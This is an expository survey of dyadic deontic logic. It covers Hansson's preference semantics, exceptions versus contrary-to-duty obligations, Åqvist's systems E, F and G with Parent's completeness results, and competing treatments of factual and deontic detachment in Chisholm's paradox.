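Hansson's operator does not satisfy strengthening of the antecedent, the principle that O(B/A) implies O(B/A ∧ C) for any C. The four-world model is a counterexample. Ot is true in it, so the principle would imply O(t/¬g), where ¬g is the condition that Jones stays at home. But O(t/¬g) is false, because in the best world where he stays at home he does not tell them.

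Any logic of this kind has to give up unrestricted strengthening of the condition in order to represent breaches. Suppose O¬m is true and we strengthen its condition to m. The result is O(¬m/m), "given that Smith murders Jones, he ought not to murder him". By Hansson's truth condition, this requires that Smith does not murder Jones in the best worlds where he murders him, which is impossible if there are any worlds where he murders him. Unrestricted strengthening would therefore mean that nothing forbidden is possible, so no obligation could be violated. Some critics objected that Hansson's conditional obligations lack the principle, but van Benthem and colleagues reply that one should expect it to fail in an account based on the most ideal worlds.

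The principle still holds in some cases. Suppose O(B/A) is true and C is permissible given A, which means that C is true in at least one of the best A-worlds. Since A and C both hold in that world, the best worlds where both hold are at least as good as it is. They are therefore among the best A-worlds, and B is true in all of them, so O(B/A ∧ C) is true. Prakken and Sergot point out that this argument assumes that any two worlds are comparable, which they consider too strong. Under that assumption, strengthening can fail only if C is impermissible given A. For unconditional obligations, this means that it can fail only if the added condition is itself a violation.

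Prakken and Sergot argue that this lets too many obligations lapse when one is violated. They imagine someone who ought not to kill and also ought not to offer people cigarettes. The obligation not to kill cannot guide a person who takes the killing as given, but the obligation not to offer cigarettes still can, and a legislator who regulates what killers ought to do should arguably respect it. Hansson's condition still allows a ranking in which the killer offers his victim a cigarette in all the best worlds where he kills. "You ought not to offer cigarettes" is then consistent with "given that you kill, you ought to offer a cigarette first".

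One could reply that the second sentence is just a bad rule, and that a logic should not rule out bad rules. Prakken and Sergot accept that the two sentences are consistent on a reading where the best worlds with a killing may be quite unlike the best worlds of all. But they think we often mean something stricter, that after a breach one should depart from the ideal as little as possible. A ranking alone does not capture this, because it contains no information about which duties the breach has made impossible and which it has left untouched. One could add this information by deriving the ranking from a list of rules, as van Benthem and colleagues do, but then the information comes from the list rather than from the ranking itself.

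### Exceptions that look like violations

Hansson's operator is also attractive for rules with exceptions because strengthening fails for it. For example, the rule that promises ought to be kept doesn't imply that promises to do immoral things ought to be kept. According to *Dyadic obligations* (2024), logicians recognised the framework early on as a landmark because it could handle both contrary-to-duty and defeasible obligations, which the usual possible-worlds models had struggled with.

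The difficulty is that it deals with them in the same way. The American philosopher John Horty made this point with some rules of table manners, which Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, uses as his main example:

1. You ought not to eat with your fingers.
2. You ought to put your napkin on your lap.
3. If the dish is asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers.

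Let f stand for "you eat with your fingers" and a for "the dish is asparagus". Rules 1 and 3 are O¬f and O(f/a). Suppose that the dish is asparagus in one of the best worlds of all. By rule 1, you do not eat with your fingers in that world. But no world is better, so it is also one of the best worlds in which the dish is asparagus, and by rule 3 you do eat with your fingers there. This contradiction means that the dish is not asparagus in any of the best worlds, so O¬a is true. The two rules about how to eat therefore imply that you ought not to have asparagus. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception.

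The cottage regulations lead to the same trouble, although their exception is only a permission. In the best worlds no cottage has a fence, but in at least one of the best worlds with a seaside cottage there is a fence. If all worlds are comparable and a seaside cottage is permissible, we can strengthen the condition and conclude that seaside cottages ought to have no fence either, which contradicts the exception. So if all worlds are comparable, a seaside cottage is not permissible, and the owner has done wrong simply by having a cottage near the beach. The same reasoning gives the right answer for an inland owner with a white fence, because he is in breach. In the ranking, having a fence and being by the sea are both conditions that exclude the best worlds, although being by the sea is not a breach.

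Prakken and Sergot conclude that treating Hansson's operator as a logic of obligations with exceptions is a mistake. They cite the logician David Makinson's observation that one can also read the ranking as one of normality, so that the formula means "B holds in all the most normal A-worlds". On that reading the operator does allow for exceptions, but it describes what usually happens given A, not what ought to happen.

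Parent's repair is to use both rankings, one for how good worlds are and one for how normal they are. He also derives the ranking of goodness from the rules in a way that takes exceptions into account. A rule overrides another when three conditions are met:

1. It is impossible to comply with both rules at once.
2. The overriding rule has a more specific condition.
3. The condition of the overriding rule is compatible with complying with the other rule.

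The third condition, which Parent takes from Tan and van der Torre, separates exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations. You can be served asparagus and still follow the general rule against eating with your fingers, so the asparagus rule overrides it. Smith cannot murder Jones and still follow the rule against murder, so the rule about murdering gently does not override it, and a gentle murder is still a violation.

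A world then counts as violating a rule only if the rule applies, you do not comply with it, and no overriding rule applies. Eating asparagus with your fingers violates nothing, so it is as good as eating soup with a spoon, and asparagus is no longer banned. But you now eat with your fingers in some of the best worlds, so rule 1 would no longer be true by Hansson's condition. Parent therefore compares only the most normal worlds in which you eat with your fingers to the most normal worlds in which you do not. If we also assume that the dish is normally not asparagus, rule 1 is true again. The napkin rule also holds for asparagus, as it should, since nothing overrides it.

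This solves Horty's problem, but the assumption about what is normal has to come from outside the rules. The assumption would be false in a restaurant that serves asparagus as often as anything else. Without it, the comparison includes diners who properly eat with their fingers, and "you ought not to eat with your fingers" is no longer true unconditionally, but only given that the dish is not asparagus. But nobody who wrote the rule would think that its truth depended on the menu.

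## The logics of Lewis and Åqvist

In the example rankings so far, any two worlds were comparable, and there was always a best world among those in which a possible condition held. Hansson's truth condition, by which O(B/A) is true if B is true in all the best A-worlds, requires neither feature, but assuming them affects which laws of conditional obligation hold.

### Conditions on the ranking

Logicians usually consider four conditions on the relation "at least as good as":

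1. Reflexivity: every world is at least as good as itself.
2. Transitivity: if u is at least as good as v, and v is at least as good as w, then u is at least as good as w.
3. Totality: of any two worlds, at least one is at least as good as the other.
4. The limit assumption: if A is true in some world, then there is a best world among those where A is true.

Reflexivity is harmless, but according to Parent's survey, some moral philosophers and economists question transitivity. Lewis rejected the limit assumption because there can be an endless sequence of ever better worlds.

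Suppose you break a promise at noon, and the sooner you apologise, the better. However soon after noon you apologise, you could have apologised sooner, so no world in which you break the promise is best. If A is the proposition that you break the promise, Hansson's condition then makes O(B/A) true for every B, because there are no best A-worlds in which B could be false. So, given that you break the promise, you ought to apologise and you also ought never to apologise.

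In work from 1973 and 1974, Lewis used a different clause, which Danielsson and van Fraassen had also proposed:

O(B/A) is true if some world with A and B is better than every world with A and not-B.

Lewis therefore did not need a best world. A world in which you break the promise and apologise after half an hour is better than every world in which you break it and do not apologise within the hour. So if you break the promise, you ought to apologise within the hour. Arson is not obligatory, because no world with a burnt house is better than every world in which you break the promise and the house is still standing. On Parent's version of the clause, O(B/A) is true if A is impossible.

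Lewis's clause still has the uncomfortable result that for every length of time, however short, you ought to apologise within it. You can meet any finite number of these obligations but not all of them, because whenever you apologise, you have already missed a shorter deadline. A defender of the limit assumption could reply that the example is unrealistic, since a friend will hardly care whether you took one millisecond or two. If all sufficiently prompt apologies are equally good, there is a best world.

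This disagreement has surprisingly little effect on the logic. Parent shows that, for transitive and total rankings, Lewis's clause yields the same laws with or without the limit assumption. Hansson's condition yields these laws too when such rankings satisfy the assumption. Lewis therefore accepts the same laws of conditional obligation as someone who uses Hansson's condition and believes that there is always a best world.

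### Two meanings of "best"

If some worlds are incomparable, "best" is ambiguous. A world is maximal if no world under consideration is better than it, and optimal if it is at least as good as all of them. Parent takes this terminology from the economist Amartya Sen and points out that deontic logicians often fail to distinguish the two. Hansson used maximality, while Spohn and Åqvist used optimality.

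Suppose someone has promised Jones to meet him this afternoon and has promised Smith, with equal seriousness, not to. Suppose also that there are only two worlds, one for each promise kept, and that neither is at least as good as the other. If "best" means maximal, both worlds are best, so she may keep either promise, and only what holds in both worlds is obligatory. If "best" means optimal, neither world is best, so everything is obligatory. Using optimality with the limit assumption therefore rules out such a pair of worlds. If the ranking is total, every maximal world is also optimal, so the two readings of "best" agree.

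### Systems E, F and G

Lennart Åqvist turned Hansson's three systems into the axiomatic systems E, F and G. He added the operators □ ("it is necessary that", meaning true in every world of the model) and ◇ ("it is possible that"). Unlike Hansson, he also allowed formulas that mix obligations with facts or put one obligation inside another. P(B/A), "B is permitted given A", is short for ¬O(¬B/A) and is true if B holds in at least one of the best A-worlds.

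All the systems contain propositional logic and the modal logic S5, in which what is necessary or possible does not vary from world to world. They add the following laws:

| Law | In words | System |
|---|---|---|
| O((B → C)/A) → (O(B/A) → O(C/A)) | Closure holds among obligations with the same condition | E |
| O(B/A) → □O(B/A) | Conditional obligations are the same in every world | E |
| □A → O(A/B) | What is necessary is obligatory under any condition | E |
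| □(A ↔ B) → (O(C/A) ↔ O(C/B)) | Necessarily equivalent conditions give the same obligations | E |
| O(A/A) | Every condition is obligatory given itself | E |
| O(C/(A ∧ B)) → O((B → C)/A) | Part of a condition can move into the content of the obligation | E |
| ◇A → (O(B/A) → P(B/A)) | Under a possible condition, whatever is obligatory is permitted | F |
| (O(B/A) ∧ O(C/A)) → O(C/(A ∧ B)) | Fulfilling one obligation does not cancel another | F+(CM) |
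| (P(B/A) ∧ O(C/A)) → O(C/(A ∧ B)) | Doing something permitted does not cancel an obligation | G |

Each system includes the laws of those above it. Parent placed the system F+(CM) between F and G. CM stands for "cautious monotony", a name from the study of non-monotonic reasoning.

The laws of E hold for any ranking of worlds, even one that is not transitive. For example, if C is obligatory given A and B, then B → C is obligatory given A. This holds because a world that is best among the A-worlds, and in which B is true, is also best among the worlds where A and B are both true. So if C is true in all the best worlds where A and B are true, B → C is true in all the best A-worlds.

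The law added in F depends on the limit assumption, which guarantees that if A is possible, there is a best A-world. Anything obligatory given A is true in that world and is therefore permitted given A. The law fails in the example of the ever earlier apologies, where apologising is both obligatory and forbidden.

The law added in F+(CM) needs a stronger version of the limit assumption, called smoothness: every A-world must either be best among the A-worlds or have a best A-world above it. Without smoothness the law can fail, but only in strange rankings. Suppose you have damaged a friend's bicycle. Apologising and paying is better than doing neither, which is better than apologising without paying. If we leave the first and last options incomparable, which violates transitivity, then only the first is maximal, so you ought to apologise and you ought to pay. But given that you apologise,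 apologising without paying is also maximal, so it no longer follows that you ought to pay.

The law added in G is rational monotony, the limited form of strengthening discussed in connection with Hansson. When Spohn axiomatised Hansson's third system in 1975, he used an equivalent formula with O((B → C)/A) in place of O(C/A).

Åqvist left open whether E and F capture exactly the laws that hold for the rankings he had in mind. A system is sound for a class of rankings if everything it proves is true in all models with such a ranking, and complete if it proves everything that is true in all of them. The question stayed open until Parent, in *Completeness of Åqvist’s Systems E and F*, proved that both systems are sound and complete. The table combines this with his other results for Hansson's condition:

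| Condition on the ranking | "Best" means maximal | "Best" means optimal |
|---|---|---|
| None | E | E |
| Reflexive or total | E | E |
| Limit assumption | F | F |
| Limit assumption, total | F | F |
| Limit assumption, transitive | F | G |
| Smooth | F+(CM) | F+(CM) |
| Smooth, total | F+(CM) | F+(CM) |
| Smooth, transitive | F+(CM) | G |
| Smooth, transitive, total | G | G |
| Transitive only | E | Unknown in 2021 |

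Surprisingly, the strong assumption of totality adds no laws on its own. Parent's proof replaces every world with infinitely many numbered copies. One copy counts as at least as good as another if its original was at least as good as the other's, or if its number is at least as high. Any two copies are comparable, because any two numbers are. But no copy of a non-optimal world is optimal, because some rival world always has a higher-numbered copy that beats it. The same obligations therefore hold in the new model, although the new ranking is usually not transitive.

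Transitivity, in contrast, leads directly to the law added in G if "best" means optimal. Suppose B is permitted given A, so B is true in some optimal A-world v. Any world w that is optimal among the worlds where A and B are both true is at least as good as v, and v is at least as good as every A-world. By transitivity, w is also optimal among the A-worlds, so everything obligatory given A is true in w. Spohn's argument that Hansson did not need to assume totality was correct for optimality, which Spohn used, but not for maximality, which Hansson used.

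Åqvist's systems also differ from Hansson's in which conditions count as possible. In Hansson's second and third systems, every condition that is not self-contradictory is possible. F and G allow models in which no world satisfies some consistent condition, such as Jones being in two cities at once. Lewis's system VN rules out conflicting obligations under every condition, even an impossible one, whereas in E, F and G everything is obligatory under an impossible condition.

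### Do all worlds have to be comparable?

The best argument against total rankings is that some choices seem to have no right answer even though the options are not equally good. Consider the two promises again, but with three worlds:

- You meet Jones on time.
- You meet Jones, but you arrive late.
- You stay away, as you promised Smith.

The world where the agent arrives on time is better than the world where they arrive late. If staying away were exactly as good as arriving late, then arriving on time would be better than staying away. But arriving a few minutes earlier hardly settles which promise to keep. It seems more accurate to say that staying away is incomparable with both.

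The maximal worlds in this ranking are the first and the third. You don't arrive late in either, so you ought not to arrive late. You are absent at the start in the third, so you may be absent at the start. The law added in G then implies that you ought not to arrive late, given that you are absent at the start. But once we set aside the first world, the second is maximal too, and it seems right that you may still turn up late for Jones. Parent uses a three-world model with the same structure to show that the law can fail for transitive rankings.

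A defender of total rankings can reply that we do not know which promise matters more. Staying away is either at least as good as meeting Jones on time or worse. If it is at least as good, it is better than arriving late, so if you are absent at the start, you ought to stay away. If it is worse, you were not permitted to be absent at the start. The law holds in both cases, and the apparent counterexample comes from combining a permission from one ranking with a permission from the other. Whether this reply works depends on whether there is always a fact about which option is better, and we cannot settle that by logic.

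Another objection is that total rankings rule out dilemmas. Goble extended Lewis's clause to rankings that are not total, requiring that no world with A and not-B is at least as good as the chosen world with A and B. With only the two original worlds, you then both ought to meet Jones and ought not to. This does not lead to deontic explosion, because the two obligations no longer combine into an obligation to do both. But we also lose harmless combinations, since we can no longer infer an obligation to apologise and pay from an obligation to apologise and an obligation to pay.

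Someone who wants neither total rankings nor dilemmas can use a third clause, which Burgess (1981) and Boutilier (1994) adopted. O(B/A) is true if for every A-world there is an A-world w at least as good, such that B is true in w and in every A-world at least as good as w. On this clause you may keep either promise. The example of the ever earlier apologies also causes no trouble, because from any breach-world you can move up the ranking to one beyond which you always apologise within the hour. Parent proves that for reflexive and transitive rankings this clause yields exactly F+(CM). Anyone who accepts the example of the late arrival should probably prefer this system to G.

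### Checking whether a formula is a law

For E, F, F+(CM) and G, there is a procedure that determines whether any given formula is a law. Parent's proof uses models in which a function, rather than a ranking, picks out the best worlds for each condition. If a formula is false somewhere in such a model, we can merge all the worlds that agree on the formula and its parts, and the formula will still be false somewhere in the smaller model. A formula with ten parts, counting itself, needs at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, worlds, so one could in principle check all the models up to that size. When Parent wrote his survey, it was not known whether finite models with a ranking would also always be enough.

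Searching for a proof is usually more practical than checking models. *Dyadic obligations* gives a proof-search method for E that uses hypersequents, which are lists of claims of the form "if all of these are true, then at least one of those is". The search always ends because it only has to consider parts of the original formula. If it fails, it yields a countermodel whose size is at most polynomial in the length of the formula. Another approach translates E into higher-order logic so that general-purpose provers can handle it. Parent describes such an implementation, which can also test whether a particular condition on the ranking is enough to validate a law.

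### Obligations that new rules withdraw

In all of these systems, adding premises never removes a conclusion. This is awkward for rules with exceptions, such as Horty's table manners. If you know only the rule against eating with your fingers, you will assume it applies to asparagus, and give up that assumption once you learn of the exception. None of these systems models this reasoning, because the general rule alone does not entail anything about asparagus.

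Parent gets this result in a semantics with two rankings, one for goodness and one for normality, by computing both from a list of rules. A conclusion follows if it is true in every model whose rankings come from the list. Adding a rule changes the rankings, so a conclusion that followed before may no longer follow. Complying with an exception makes a world no worse, as we saw, but in the normality ranking the general expectation still counts, though less than the more specific one. If people normally eat no asparagus but normally do eat it in restaurants, a restaurant visit without asparagus is the least normal case.

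Parent proves that if O(B/A) is on the list and no rule on the list overrides it, then O(B/(A ∧ C)) follows for every C compatible with A and B. This also answers Prakken and Sergot's objection about the killer and the cigarettes. If the list forbids killing and forbids offering cigarettes, it follows that someone who kills ought not to offer a cigarette, since he can still comply with that rule. It does not follow that he ought not to kill given that he kills, because killing is incompatible with complying with the rule against it.

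The method gives a less welcome result for Chisholm's story. If Jones goes without telling his neighbours, he violates only the duty to tell them if he goes. If he stays at home without telling them, he violates only the duty to go. Parent counts one world as at least as good as another if every rule violated in the first is also violated in the second, so these two worlds are incomparable. His clause for obligation resembles Goble's and allows dilemmas. It follows that, given that Jones has not told his neighbours, he both ought to go and ought not to go. We would again have to add that helping matters more than giving notice to get the more plausible advice that he ought to go anyway. Parent names priorities among obligations as the main extension still to be developed.

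## When a conditional obligation yields an unconditional one

Jones does not go to help his neighbours, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming. Most people would conclude that he ought not to tell them, but this does not follow in the logics of Hansson, Lewis and Åqvist.

Logicians call the step from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one detachment. Following the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who wrote about conditional oughts in 1975, they distinguish two forms of it:

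- Factual detachment: from O(B/A) and the fact A, infer that B is obligatory.
- Deontic detachment: from O(B/A) and the obligation OA, infer that B is obligatory.

Factual and deontic detachment each look reasonable on their own. By factual detachment, if a borrower ought to pay a fine when her book is late, and it is late, she ought to pay the fine. By deontic detachment, if a surgeon ought to operate this morning, and ought to wash his hands if he operates, he ought to wash his hands. But a logic cannot accept both principles without restriction. On Chisholm's set, deontic detachment leads from Og and O(t/g) to Ot, and factual detachment leads from ¬g and O(¬t/¬g) to O¬t, which again produces a contradiction.

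### Why the ranking allows only one form

Hansson's truth condition makes deontic detachment valid. Suppose OA and O(B/A) are true, and let w be any of the best worlds. A is true in w because OA is true. No world is better than w, so w is also one of the best A-worlds. B is true in all the best A-worlds because O(B/A) is true, so B is true in w. Since w could be any of the best worlds, OB is true.

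We can also derive this in Åqvist's weakest system, E. One of its laws lets us move part of a condition into the content of the obligation, so we can infer O(A → B) from O(B/A). OB then follows from OA and O(A → B) by closure.

Factual detachment fails in the four-world model of Chisholm's story. If w3 is the actual world, ¬g and O(¬t/¬g) are both true, but O¬t is false, because Jones tells his neighbours in w1, the best world. Jones's staying at home is a fact about the actual world and does not change which worlds are best.

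In the early 1980s, the Dutch philosopher Job van Eck described a dilemma. If a conditional duty never yields an unconditional one, it never determines what anyone should do. If it always yields one when its condition is true, contradictions follow.

The first half of the dilemma is a problem for the ranking semantics precisely when the obligations are contrary-to-duty. Deontic detachment requires the condition to be obligatory, but the condition of a contrary-to-duty obligation is forbidden, so by axiom D it cannot also be obligatory. Deontic detachment therefore never yields an obligation to apologise for a broken promise, although it can yield the surgeon's obligation to wash his hands.

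In Forrester's story, factual detachment alone yields an unconditional obligation to murder gently, and closure then leads to the same contradiction as before, so the second half does not depend on deontic detachment.

### Conditional duties as counterfactuals

One way to keep factual detachment, proposed by Peter Mott in 1973, is to combine the one-place O with the counterfactual conditional. A □→ B means "if A were the case, B would be the case". Roughly, it is true if B is true in the A-worlds most similar to the actual world. The two conditional duties become g □→ Ot and ¬g □→ O¬t.

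If Jones does not go, the most similar world in which he does not go is the actual one, so ¬g □→ O¬t makes O¬t true. Ot does not follow from Og and g □→ Ot, because g □→ Ot only concerns what would be obligatory if he went. People who give up deontic detachment in this way argue that the duty to tell applies only in ideal circumstances and does not guide Jones's actions if he stays at home.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this proposal has several advantages. The four sentences are consistent and independent, both conditional duties have the same form, and there is only one kind of "ought". The formula Og ∧ ¬g expresses the violation.

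James Tomberlin objected in 1981 that a sentence beginning "it ought to be that if" should be translated as O(g □→ t). This translation brings the contradiction back. Jones goes in every ideal world, and g □→ t is true in every ideal world. A counterfactual with a true antecedent and a false consequent is false, so Jones also tells his neighbours in every ideal world, and Ot is true. But ¬g and ¬g □→ O¬t still yield O¬t.

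Tomberlin's argument relies on the principle that we should choose the stronger of two plausible translations. The encyclopedia replies that neither translation entails the other, so it is unclear in what sense his is stronger. If only one of two acceptable translations produces a contradiction, that is a reason to choose the other.

Comesaña's *Normative Requirements and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* uses an example about sin and repentance to show what goes wrong if we instead put O outside both counterfactuals. Suppose "if you sin, you ought to repent" means that in every ideal world you would repent if you sinned. In some ideal worlds you are a saint who would sin only if you had a very different character, and a person with that character might not repent. The counterfactual is false in such a world, so there would be no duty to repent. The similarity of worlds is separate from their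 goodness, and nothing guarantees that the two fit together in the way this translation requires.

Gentle murder is a harder case for Mott's own translation. Because the translation validates factual detachment, it leads to a contradiction unless closure is given up. Translating a sentence differently can answer Tomberlin's argument, but it doesn't help here because the duty already has the form Mott recommends.

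Judith Decew, also in 1981, criticised factual detachment itself. Suppose I will not keep my promise, and that I ought to apologise if I do not keep it. It does not follow that I ought to apologise, because as long as I can still keep the promise, I ought to keep it, and I have nothing to apologise for. In her view, the condition must be both true and settled, or unalterable, before the unconditional obligation follows.

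Loewer and Belzer raise the same difficulty for the logic that Azizah al-Hibri published in 1978, which has factual detachment as an axiom. Arabella ought to buy a train ticket but does not, and al-Hibri's logic implies that she ought not to call her grandmother to say she is coming. This may be right once the last chance to buy a ticket has passed. But the logic cannot represent time, so it implies that Arabella never had a duty to call, even in the morning, when she could and should have bought the ticket.

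### Keeping only deontic detachment

Hansson and Lewis took the opposite course. The case for it is that people cannot escape a duty by neglecting another duty it depends on. If Jones ought to go, and ought to tell his neighbours if he goes, then he ought to tell them, and his plan to spend the day in bed does not excuse him from either duty.

This is sensible while he can still go, but not after he has missed the last train. The neighbours then need to look for help elsewhere, yet the only unconditional conclusion about telling them that follows in the logic is that he ought to say he is coming. Loewer and Belzer also object that the formula Og means the wrong thing. "Arabella ought to buy a ticket" is about an obligation she has in this world, where much has already gone wrong, not about what she does in perfect worlds.

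They suggest reading O(B/A) as a prima facie obligation, one that A gives us a reason to fulfil but that other facts can defeat. Their example is the Riggs case, in which a man had murdered his grandfather and stood to inherit under the grandfather's will. The will was valid, which was a reason to hand over the money, but the court refused because nobody should profit from his own wrongdoing. On this reading factual detachment should fail, because the condition may be true without being the only relevant fact.

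Comesaña defends the ranking semantics without adding any form of factual detachment. He argues from requirements of rationality, such as "if you believe that it is raining, you ought to believe that it is precipitating". Suppose I believe that it is raining only because I am gloomy and have not yet opened my eyes. Factual detachment would imply that I ought to believe that it is precipitating, although I have no evidence for it. Worse, every proposition entails itself, so I would be obliged to believe that it is raining simply because I already do.

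Yet the requirement matters. If Mary and John both believe without evidence that it is raining, and only Mary believes that it is precipitating, we criticise her less. The ranking represents this by putting a consistent mistake above an inconsistent one, but neither Mary nor John gains an unconditional duty to believe anything. Comesaña thinks contrary-to-duty obligations likewise rank ways of doing wrong, and that doing wrong does not change what one ought to do.

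This answers half of van Eck's dilemma, since a conditional duty that ranks options has a use. The analogy is less convincing for reparations. John can always repair his position by dropping the belief about rain, and he ought to do so. Someone who broke a promise last Friday cannot undo the breach. If she asks what she ought to do now, the answer seems to be that she ought to apologise, and not only that apologising is the better way of having done wrong.

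### Waiting until the condition is settled

Decew's criticism suggests a compromise, which is to detach the duty to apologise only once it is settled that the promise is broken. Greenspan had argued for a similar view in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the principle as □A ∧ O(B/A) → OB, where □A means that A is settled in some sense. Carmo and Jones also restrict factual detachment to facts that are fixed.

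One argument for the principle starts from the idea that "ought" implies "can". If it is settled that you will not fulfil your primary obligation, you can no longer fulfil it, so that obligation lapses and the contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect.

Loewer and Belzer show that a settled condition is still not enough to yield an unconditional obligation. Suppose you ought to apologise if you have broken your promise, and you have, but your friend has also asked you never to contact her again. O(a/¬k) remains true, because in the best worlds where you break the promise she has made no such request. But it would be wrong to conclude that you ought to apologise. They therefore also require the condition to be ethically sufficient, meaning that whenever it is settled and it is still open whether B happens, no further fact affects whether B is obligatory or forbidden.

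With this addition, Loewer and Belzer can accept both forms of detachment. While Arabella can still buy the ticket, she ought to buy it, and deontic detachment yields that she ought to call. After she has missed her chance, factual detachment yields that she ought not to call. The two duties hold at different times, so they do not contradict each other. Chisholm does not say whether buying or not buying a ticket is ethically sufficient for the duty about calling. Loewer and Belzer think this is one reason people hesitate to draw either conclusion.

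The compromise gives poor advice when the breach is certain but avoidable. If Jones can phone only at noon but could still leave at two, it is not settled at noon that he will stay at home. The compromise therefore implies that he ought to phone, even if he has no intention of going and his neighbours will wait for him all afternoon. A strict moralist may accept this on the grounds that Jones ought to phone and then go, but the neighbours would probably prefer that he didn't phone.

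The gentle murder case is awkward too. If nothing is settled until Smith acts, the murder and the way he does it are settled at the same moment, so the duty to be gentle never takes effect while he can still fulfil it. The dog and the warning sign raise a similar problem. An owner who could give away his dog tomorrow has not settled whether he will keep it, but there ought to be a sign at his house today.

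Another problem arises once the condition is settled. If only what is still possible can be obligatory, "Jones ought to go" stops being true when the last train leaves, and he no longer violates any current obligation. Loewer and Belzer use a further operator to say that he was earlier obligated to go. How to model what is settled is a subject for logics of time and action.

### Letting one conclusion defeat the other

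In 1998 Daniel Bonevac proposed keeping both forms of detachment but making them defeasible. He uses a conditional A > B, which is true if B holds in all the worlds that are normal with respect to A. From A and A > B we may infer B unless we have contrary information.

In the promise example, the primary duty Ok and O(k > ¬a) support the conclusion that you ought not to apologise, while the broken promise and ¬k > Oa support the conclusion that you ought to. When all four premises are present, factual detachment takes precedence, so we may infer only Oa. Someone who doesn't know the promise was broken can still conclude that there will be no need to apologise, and withdraw that conclusion when they find out.

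The Internet Encyclopedia objects that this treats a violated duty as a defeated one. But Bonevac can still represent the broken promise as a violation, because Ok remains among the premises. He withdraws only the derived duty not to apologise. The encyclopedia holds that this duty is still in force and that you violate it by apologising.

Whether this matters depends on the example. It seems harsh to say that someone who apologises for a broken promise commits a second violation by apologising. But suppose again that Jones should have phoned at noon and left at two. At one o'clock he has not phoned, although he could still go. He has already failed in a duty, and not leaving at two does not undo that. In Bonevac's logic, the missed call cannot count as a violation, because the fact that Jones does not go removes the duty to phone.

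### What the speaker takes for granted

Saint-Croix and Thomason, in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, also respond to the paradox, drawing on how people use the word "ought". They argue that it has no single solution because it consists of several problems, one of which has nothing to do with conditionals. Jones ought to help his neighbours, but he will not, so he ought to tell them that he is not coming. Each of these statements seems true, but it does not seem true that he ought both to help them and to tell them he is not coming, although this follows from the two duties in standard deontic logic.

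They use a card game to study this without moral distractions. There are two cards on the table, a queen on the left and a two on the right, and a player chooses one card in each of two rounds. The payoffs are as follows:

| First choice | Second choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Queen | $500 |
| Queen | Two | $0 |
| Two | Queen | $250 |
| Two | Two | $350 |

The player ought to choose the queen first. If he chooses the two instead, he ought to choose the two again, since $350 is more than $250. Combining these pieces of advice gives the queen followed by the two, which pays nothing.

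Saint-Croix and Thomason therefore evaluate "ought" relative to a context, the set of possibilities the speaker treats as open. Before the first round, the context contains all four rows. Once we state that the player chose the two, only the last two rows remain, and the second "ought" applies only to those. We cannot combine two oughts that depend on different contexts.

The second problem is how "if" and "ought" interact. If we simply combine a counterfactual with "ought", then "if Jones does not help, he ought not to tell them he is coming" comes out false. In the most similar world where he does not help, everything else is the same, including his promise. The best options from there still include helping, so we get only the pointless duty "if he does not help, he ought to help". Saint-Croix and Thomason fix this by having the condition restrict the context too, so that the "ought" after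 "if he does not help" covers only possibilities in which he does not help.

As a result, factual detachment is no longer strictly valid. If the context includes worlds where Jones goes, "he does not go" can be true while "he ought not to tell them" is false. But once somebody asserts that he does not go, the context no longer includes those worlds, and "he ought not to tell them" becomes true. Saint-Croix and Thomason call such an inference pragmatically valid, a notion they take from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. This explains why people find factual detachment natural even though it is not strictly valid.

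The third problem concerns standing rules, such as "if you receive a bill, you ought to pay it". Deontic detachment seems useful for applying such rules, and one could allow for it by putting "ought" in front of the whole conditional. Saint-Croix and Thomason find no good linguistic evidence for this. "If you are sick, you may take the day off" gives permission on condition of illness, and it is hard to see what permitting the whole conditional would mean. They instead treat standing rules as generic statements, which tolerate exceptions, like "she jogs home from work". From the generic rule we infer by default what to do about a particular bill. Someone who is short of money will say "I ought to pay it, but I can't yet" rather than "no, I don't have to".

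On this account each of Chisholm's sentences is true in a suitable context, but no single context suits them all. This leaves open how easily a speaker can change the context. Saint-Croix and Thomason suggest that, by default, practical oughts take for granted only what is beyond the agent's control. But in their example, saying "he will not go" changes the context, even though Jones presumably could go. If so, Smith could announce that he will murder Jones and truthfully add that he ought to do it gently. To prevent this, we would have to insist that people may not take their own future wrongdoing for granted, which is close to requiring that the breach be settled.

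### Rules and judgments

Won (2021), in *Chisholm’s Paradox Revisited*, agrees that detachment is not the whole problem but rejects the idea that the sentences need different contexts. She distinguishes three situations that fit Chisholm's words:

1. Jones can still catch a train. He ought to go and tell his neighbours.
2. There are no trains because of the weather. It would have been good to go, but he has no obligation to, and he ought not to tell them he is coming.
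3. Jones is a firefighter whose job is to help, and he has missed the last train. He ought not to tell them he is coming, but it is still his duty to go, and he is violating it.

Only the third involves a contrary-to-duty obligation in force. According to Won, an adequate theory of it has to show that the primary duty is violated, that a new duty follows, and that the two do not pull Jones in different directions. She calls this the CTD trilemma, because each version of the ranking semantics that she considers meets only two of the requirements:

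| Version | The duty is violated | A new duty follows | No tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual world may fall short of the best | Yes | No | Yes |
| The actual world is always one of the best | No | Yes | Yes |
| Factual detachment holds and deontic detachment does not | Yes | Yes | No |

In the third version, Jones ought to go and ought not to tell, so in the best worlds he goes without telling, which conflicts with the duty to tell if he goes. The second version is worse than the table shows, because O¬t is still false if a world where Jones goes and tells is as good as the actual one. For the new duty to follow in every case, the actual world would have to be the only best world, and then whatever happens would be obligatory, as in Mally's logic of 1926.

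Won's solution is that "ought" can express either a rule or a judgment. A rule, such as a firefighter's duty to help, remains in force when someone breaks it. A judgment states the best course in the circumstances and changes with them. She compares this with "normally" and "presumably". If the campus bookshop is normally busy in the afternoon and you find it empty, you can no longer say that it is presumably busy today, but you can still say that it normally is.

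Her formal system adapts one that Frank Veltman developed for "normally" and "presumably" in 1996. It represents what an agent accepts by a set of worlds that are still possible and a ranking. The meaning of a sentence is the change it makes:

- Accepting a rule O(B/A) changes the ranking so that, among the A-worlds, worlds with B rank above otherwise similar worlds without it.
- Accepting a fact removes the worlds in which it is false and leaves the ranking rules alone.
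- A judgment changes nothing. It is a test of whether B holds in the best A-worlds that remain.

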